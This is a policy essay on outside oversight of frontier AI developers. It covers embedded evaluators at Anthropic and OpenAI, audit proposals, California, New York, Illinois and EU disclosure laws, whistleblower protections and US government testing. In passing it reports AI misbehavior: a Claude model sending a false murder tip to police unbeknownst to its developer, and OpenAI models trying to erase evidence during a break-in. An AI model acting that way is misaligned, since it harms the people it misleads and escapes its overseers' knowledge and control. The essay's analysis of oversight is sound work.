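METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been blunter in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's complaints was that Anthropic had relied on a staff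 survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Apollo's team of six will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

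METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding success. METR can choose what to investigate in that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work. That seems right, because Goodfire's main audience is the company, which makes its work closer to consulting than to public oversight.

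Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the most important restriction: Transluce may publish results only about released models, although it will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found an internal model behaving like the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in, it couldn't tell the public.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This may be one of the most useful parts of the agreement, because the committee can halt a release and will now have evidence from people whom the chief executive doesn't employ. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. However, OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce plans to publish those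 requests and OpenAI's answers.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in conversation unless the company formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from published office gossip, but it also gives the company some control over whether its staff's most candid remarks become public. If OpenAI refuses to attest to a claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI isn't supposed to redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

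Even a small redaction can remove important evidence. In 2025 OpenAI asked METR to delete a reference to differences between a published paper and an earlier draft, saying that drafts are confidential. METR (2025) had mentioned the differences while describing how OpenAI responded to METR's advice to set clearer criteria for the Preparedness Framework's thresholds. METR disclosed the deletion and kept its conclusions, but readers lost some of the evidence about OpenAI's response.

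Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants the right to request delays so that it has time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is a sensible reason, and security researchers commonly give companies such time so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. But a delay could also keep bad news from the public until after a launch, so its length matters.

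Many safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion but welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

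### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Both sit near the employees, see internal records and can follow a problem over months instead of arriving for a single inspection.

US bank examiners have much more power than METR's staff. They work for government agencies and have a legal right to inspect a bank's records and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose or dismiss them. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it, or remove its executives. METR's staff have none of these powers. They are at Anthropic at the company's invitation and can't delay a training run or a release.

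In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants them. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

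Gyges is right about the lack of authority. The suggestion that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight is harder to accept, because METR had already published a damaging review of Anthropic's work in May and published another in November. Personal ties may have softened those reviews in ways outsiders can't detect, but they didn't stop METR from criticizing the company.

METR can also tell the public what it thinks, unlike bank examiners, whose reports are confidential. Even the bank usually can't reveal them. Public statements are METR's only way to put pressure on the company, so redactions weaken it more than they would weaken a regulator, who could act on secret evidence.

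Legal powers also don't help if nobody uses them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified problems at the bank but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough.

### Proposals for independent audits

An audit goes further than most of this work because it checks a company's claims and conduct against a standard, whereas an evaluator may answer whatever question it has agreed on with the company. Gomez and colleagues propose internal auditors who would report to the board. Other proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have outsiders do the audits.

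Amodei proposes that every frontier developer host evaluators who would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei also wants them to verify any promise to slow down, which would make a joint pause easier to agree on. Apollo similarly argues for giving evaluators access equivalent to an employee's.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, proposed a fuller system with colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. It describes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited length to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The higher levels address a weakness of the current agreements, under which evaluators mostly have to assume that the company is honest about which records exist.

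The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets out the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot. In July, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate serious incidents. It described what they should ask, what access they would need and how they should share their findings.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, worries that auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make precise, standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and that researchers don't have settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to release more of the underlying evidence, so that a wider group of researchers can work out what the standards should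 be.

Cotra's objection is strong for questions such as whether a model is safe. It is weaker for questions of fact that an auditor can answer without new science, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether it monitored every internal use of a model, and whether its leadership overruled its advisers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside their access.

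Few people have the expertise to do outside evaluations. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes a statement that METR and similar groups "feel woefully under-resourced" and struggle to run all the evaluations that companies and governments request. METR now has people or projects at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the oversight of two leading developers at once. The people best able to do this work can also usually get jobs at the companies. OpenAI's agreements include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts, which can limit the damage from such moves but won't increase the number of auditors.

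Money is a smaller problem for the leading evaluators than it used to be. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a lot for a nonprofit but very little compared with what frontier developers spend. Outside audits, like internal ones, take up the company's staff time. Large developers can spare the time, but at a smaller company the same audit could take up much of the safety team's week.

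The companies' best argument for limiting access is the need for secrecy. Every additional person with access to a model's weights or training methods gives spies and thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Working on the developer's premises and equipment, as the new agreements require, reduces this risk but makes the evaluators more dependent on the developer.

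This dependence is the hardest objection to answer. Anthropic itself thinks that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Refusing payment, as Transluce does, removes the most obvious conflict. But evaluators still need access to the company's models, and the companies that METR has assessed have also given it access and credits for its other research. If an evaluator embarrasses a company, the company may not invite it back and can choose a more lenient one next time. This pressure would mostly disappear if a public body assigned the evaluators and paid them from a levy on all developers, but only a law could make developers accept evaluators they hadn't chosen.

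## Legal duties to disclose and protection for whistleblowers

Some disclosure by AI developers is now mandatory. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that begin to apply on January 1, 2027, and the EU's AI Act has its own rules for the most capable models. These laws mainly require companies to put their practices in writing and report serious accidents to officials. None of them requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

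### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later retraining (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, but most apply only to "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

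A large developer's framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses, how it reduces the risks and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover internal deployment, including the danger that a model gets around oversight. A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and involves a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If the company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

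Developers must publish a transparency report with each new model, and a system card can serve as one. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

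SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries give the state some view of models that may never reach customers. Both the summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the office must give the legislature and governor a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymized and combined.

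### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act ended up similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protection, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final law dropped both and lowered the fines.

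Most of the remaining differences make New York's law stricter. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Large developers will pay its costs and must file a statement naming their main owners. The office can adopt new reporting rules without new legislation, a power that SB 53 doesn't give California's emergency office.

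Illinois revived the audits in July 2026, when it became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits and the duty to publish a framework start only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere.

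### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the Act.

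A company that signs the code must write a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each covered model, generally by the time the model goes on the market. The report covers the tests, the remaining risks and the company's reasons for considering them acceptable. The code also generally expects outside evaluators to take part, with exceptions, for example when the company can't find qualified ones. Officials in Brussels therefore receive a much fuller account than officials in California. The public may receive less, because companies have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

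### Deadlines and penalties

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would impose similar duties across the United States (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026, as introduced).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
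| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 24 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
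| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general and the new office | EU AI Office | US attorney general and states that opt in |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Not enacted |

Gallagher doubts that a $1 million penalty would deter a company like OpenAI, which investors valued at $730 billion. The EU's maximum penalty of 3 percent of yearly revenue is more serious, since it would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

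No fines are publicly known under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office's requests for information in August 2026 are the main formal step so far. In Illinois, only the attorney general will be able to enforce the law, and the maximum penalties will be the same as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

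### Which deadline covered the false police tip?

In October 2026, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about a false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent 81 days earlier. There was probably no legal deadline for disclosing it.

SB 53's deadlines cover only frontier models, and Anthropic hasn't published how much computing power it used to train Haiku 4.5. Even if it used enough for the model to qualify, the event would still have to be a "critical safety incident". SB 53 defines this as any of four events: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, causing death or injury; a catastrophic risk comes true; the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury; or a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The tip injured nobody, and Claude misled the police rather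 than Anthropic.

Even if the tip had qualified, California's 15 days would have started on the day Anthropic discovered it, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time. New York's 72 hours start when the company knows enough to believe that an incident has happened, which at least stops it from delaying the deadline with a long internal review. But New York's law wasn't in force, and it defines an incident the same way California's does.

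Under the EU code, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A tip that led to a wrongful arrest in Europe might fall into one of these categories, but a tip that Philadelphia's system marked as spam does not.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest. It counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody gets hurt, but it doesn't define the phrase. Anthropic could argue that it never lost control, since it had told Claude to invent tasks and carry them out. But the better reading, at least in ordinary English, is that a company has lost control of a model that contacts the police about a murder without anyone at the company knowing. On that reading, Anthropic would have had 72 hours to report the incident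 once it learned the facts.

However, the report would have gone confidentially to the Commerce Department. In all the American texts, the usual deadlines are for reports to a regulator and don't require the company to tell the people affected. Only the 24-hour rule can lead to a call to the local police, and it applies only when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

It is harder to say whether California or EU rules required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in caused no known injuries or billion-dollar losses, so California would have had to rely on the deception clause. OpenAI's models had sometimes tried to erase evidence, but the state would also have needed to show that this materially raised catastrophic risk. The EU code's five-day deadline fits a cyberattack better, but it isn't clear that the code applied, because OpenAI never put the prototype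 mainly responsible on the European market. OpenAI announced its role a day after realizing it, so a deadline would have made little difference. Still, a law on critical safety incidents defines them poorly if it may not cover this one.

### Companies that judge themselves

Critics of the transparency laws often complain that the company writes the framework, decides whether it has complied and holds the evidence. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measured the law against ten principles of AI governance and found that it only partly or vaguely satisfied them.

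According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier, stronger version of California's bill required large developers to publish their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The bill passed without either requirement.

Making a framework binding also gives companies a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic's separate, thinner compliance document is an example. Ambiguous wording makes a framework harder to enforce, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows. When OpenAI released the model in February 2026, SB 53 was already in force, and it punishes large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. But a prosecutor would first have had to prove that the disputed wording in OpenAI's framework required the missing safeguards.

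Audits would help with part of this, because someone other than the company would examine the evidence. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says Illinois's auditors confirm that companies comply "with their own standards". Gallagher objects that an auditor who checks a company against an undemanding framework will find that it passed, and points instead to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for the government to set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

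Defenders of SB 53 reply that transparency requirements were the most that could be enacted. In 2024 California's legislature approved a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to undergo yearly audits, but Newsom vetoed it. Gallagher, though critical of SB 53, accepts that legislators had to build on the industry's existing approach to get anything passed. The policy analyst Dean Ball considers it a strength that the law is not prescriptive.

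SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as official filings. It exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. That exemption would probably cover Anthropic's first explanation of its break-ins, which it later corrected, but would not protect a company that knowingly hid a failed test.

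The defense explains why the laws are written this way, and a ban on lying is worth having. But the attorney general can't punish a false statement without learning that it is false, and companies are unlikely to volunteer this. Until the audits begin in Illinois, an employee is the most likely source of that information.

### Military and national security uses

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A developer's framework therefore wouldn't have to cover the danger of more than 50 people dying when the armed forces lawfully use its model to choose targets. Whether an operation was lawful could be disputed, but a state attorney general would struggle to prove that a classified operation broke the law.

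Both SB 53 and New York's law allow redactions for national security. SB 53 also does not apply wherever it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract might release the developer from a duty to publish. New York's law has no such exception.

Supplying a new frontier model to the Pentagon would require a transparency report under California law, unless a contract conflicted with that requirement. The law treats giving a model to any third party for use as deployment, but it excludes access that is mainly for evaluation, so lending the model to a government tester would not require a report.

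The FRONTIER Act deals more directly with confidential national security deployments. It would let a developer delay publishing its report on such a deployment until the model's first ordinary release, as long as the Commerce Department had the report by the time the deployment began. At least one civilian agency would then know about the model, but the public might never see the report if no ordinary release followed.

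The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Act still covers a model sold to both the public and an army, because of its civilian market. The exclusion refers to "systems", the products built on models, so it is less clear how the Act would treat a general-purpose model trained only for an armed force. All these laws regulate suppliers, while proposals in the US Senate would address what the Pentagon itself reports.

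### Congress and the state laws

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would require every large developer to have a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough.

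These organizations would resemble the licensed bodies that Hadfield and Clark proposed. They would have access to staff and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't hold back bad news. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is about as vague as the ones companies set themselves, but an outside organization would apply it instead of the company.

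If such an organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal deployment. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The company could challenge the order in court.

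In return, states would lose the power to impose their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says this would prevent a patchwork of state rules. On paper the trade favors safety, since the bill is stricter than the state laws on most points. Much would depend on how willing the Commerce Department was to use its new powers, because if it did little, states could no longer write tougher rules themselves. State attorneys general who opted in could still sue under the federal law.

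The bill had made little progress by September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no action after the bill's referral to two committees in July. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee session on the bill in September and, after the Hugging Face attack, hoped to add language on containing models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that committees had approved 11 other related AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by September 17.

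Earlier attempts to override the states offered less in exchange. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the order doesn't cancel any state law by itself. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override the states but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or outside verification, Gallagher reports. A June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

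The argument continued in October, when the libertarian Cato Institute responded to Senator Maria Cantwell's own framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law must replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. This objection is weaker against the frontier laws than against state AI laws in general, because long passages of the California and New York laws are the same and a company that meets the stricter deadline meets both.

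### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit the month before, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

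Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the practice within days and released most former employees from their promises.

The agreements had probably worked for years without OpenAI having to enforce them, since few people would risk most of their savings to test the threat. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they were worried about involved nothing illegal. SB 53 partly fills that gap.

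### Where a worried employee can go

An employee who finds a danger can first report it inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel and to give the person who reported the danger monthly updates. Each quarter, the company must share the reports with its directors and officers, except anyone accused in them, so a chief executive can't easily keep a warning from the board.

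The employee can also report to California's attorney general or a federal authority. A developer may not punish such reports or forbid them by contract. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief during the case.

These rights belong only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who finds a hidden test result may not qualify. CalMatters' bill history shows that an earlier version covered every employee. The report must also concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A safety researcher alarmed by something like the false police tip might therefore have no protection under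 SB 53.

California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but only when they report a suspected violation of law. New York's RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protections. From January 2027, Illinois will require confidential reporting channels and protect employees who use them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Employees who think a company has misled its investors can report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can pay rewards for such reports and bars agreements that impede them. Once Anthropic or OpenAI is listed, federal law will also protect its staff if they report securities fraud to a supervisor or to Congress. Protection for reporting other dangers to Congress is less certain, because SB 53 doesn't mention Congress and courts haven't settled whether it counts as "a federal authority". California's general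 whistleblower law does protect employees who testify about lawbreaking to a public body holding an inquiry.

Disclosures to the press have the least protection. None of the American laws described here prevents a developer from firing employees who give confidential documents to a reporter, or from suing them for breach of contract. The EU's whistleblower directive offers more protection. It has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and it applies to contractors and former staff as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes public if official channels have failed or the danger to the public is imminent.

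Most of these routes are unavailable for classified information. An employee with a clearance can't lawfully give it to California's attorney general, a journalist or a manager who isn't cleared, and SB 53 can't override federal secrecy law. The employee has to use approved channels, such as the inspector general of the agency concerned or, under special procedures, the intelligence committees of Congress. Federal law protects employees of Pentagon contractors who report serious dangers or lawbreaking through these channels, and separate rules cover work on intelligence contracts. The European directive also leaves secrecy laws in place.

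The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and others from both parties introduced in May 2025, would give AI workers throughout the United States clearer protection. It would cover employees and independent contractors who report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Justice Department or Congress. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of lives that the danger must threaten.

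Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to federal court if the department didn't decide it within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Companies couldn't use employment contracts to waive these rights or force disputes into private arbitration, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's couldn't stop a former employee from warning a regulator. The bill would not protect someone who went to the press.

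## Government testing before release

Government testers can look for dangers in a model instead of waiting for a worried employee to speak up, but American testers still need the developer to hand the model over. Until mid-2026, civilians at CAISI did most of this work. An executive order that June gave the central role to the NSA, and the White House has kept the resulting rules private.

### CAISI's agreements

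CAISI made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026.

Under the agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its release. Developers often supply a version with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Specialists from other agencies can join in, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

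CAISI has no power to block a model's release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could influence how and when a model came out. A developer that gets a bad result can fix the model, dispute the finding or release it anyway.

In May NIST said that more than 40 evaluations had been completed, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Some accounts confuse this figure with the number of published reports. Outsiders can't tell from it which models did badly, or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

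### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Much of it is about defending government networks against hackers who use AI, but its third section, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a testing process. The order gave the job to the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian government networks), with a deadline of 60 days. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

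The process begins with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. The agencies also set the score at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director then decides whether a particular model qualifies. The director first consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others at the Pentagon; the Commerce Department is not on the list.

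The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't be covered. CAISI's remit is wider and includes biological and chemical weapons.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order places this release before the public one, so the public might wait longer than 30 days, although many summaries describe the period as 30 days before public release. The government and the developer choose the partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. Another part of the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that might get access to covered models. The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, Anthropic's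 early-access program for defenders, except that the government helps choose the participants.

An earlier draft had a 90-day period. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the change because it would let companies take part without delaying their releases. The 30-day period is still more than three times as long as OpenAI's own staff reportedly had for GPT-4o. But if the review runs alongside final launch preparations, a serious finding could arrive when the company is least willing to act on it.

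The section ends by stating that it doesn't authorize any mandatory license, clearance or permit for new models. Officials therefore can't base a licensing system on this order, but the order doesn't limit their powers under other laws. Later the same month, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's newest models.

### Why a company can't decline the label

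Handing over a model is voluntary, but the NSA's director can label a model "covered" without the developer's consent. Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, as saying that developers can decline the program but not the label.

The NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model it had never received, so a developer that stays out of the program can probably avoid the label until launch. After that, the agency can get the model as any customer would. It shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model scored, and the order gives the company no way to appeal.

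The order attaches no penalty to the label, so the label's effect depends on how others treat it. The law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis of the order warns that voluntary programs tend to become expected practice once most of an industry joins, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. The firm also notes that federal standards normally go through public comment, and that a classified threshold will not. Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, because their own governments may object if they submit a model to an American intelligence agency.

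Companies felt such pressure even before the framework existed. In July, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that developers, mindful of the recent order against Anthropic, needed to keep the government happy. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI worked closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The White House insisted that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. That may be accurate, but OpenAI wasn't choosing entirely freely, because it had just seen a rival lose its product to a government order.

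### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but didn't publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" the framework to everyone.

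The public's knowledge of the framework therefore comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers a model if it is closed (the company keeps the weights to itself), has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. The latter also sounds broader than hacking, the only danger the order's benchmark measures, and outsiders can't tell how this criterion relates to the benchmark.

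Officials from several agencies will share the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, detailed logs record who uses it, and employees have only limited access. The reports don't make clear whose employees these are. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, thinks the rule may restrict the developer's own staff. That would be a major change, because it would stop a company from using a new model internally while the government was testing it. But the order calls for protection against "insider risk" when the government receives a model, which suggests the limits may apply mainly to the officials who handle it.

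Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions, so reviewers will test something close to what customers get. But a review tied to a launch date would miss internal prototypes like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and reportedly includes an assurance that it doesn't restrict them after release. The exclusion covers the Chinese models that most worry US officials, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though Chinese companies would probably not have joined a voluntary American program anyway. American developers of open models have one less obstacle to a release, but Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

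### CAISI stops reporting on American models

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The NSA must consult him when it decides whether a model is covered. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

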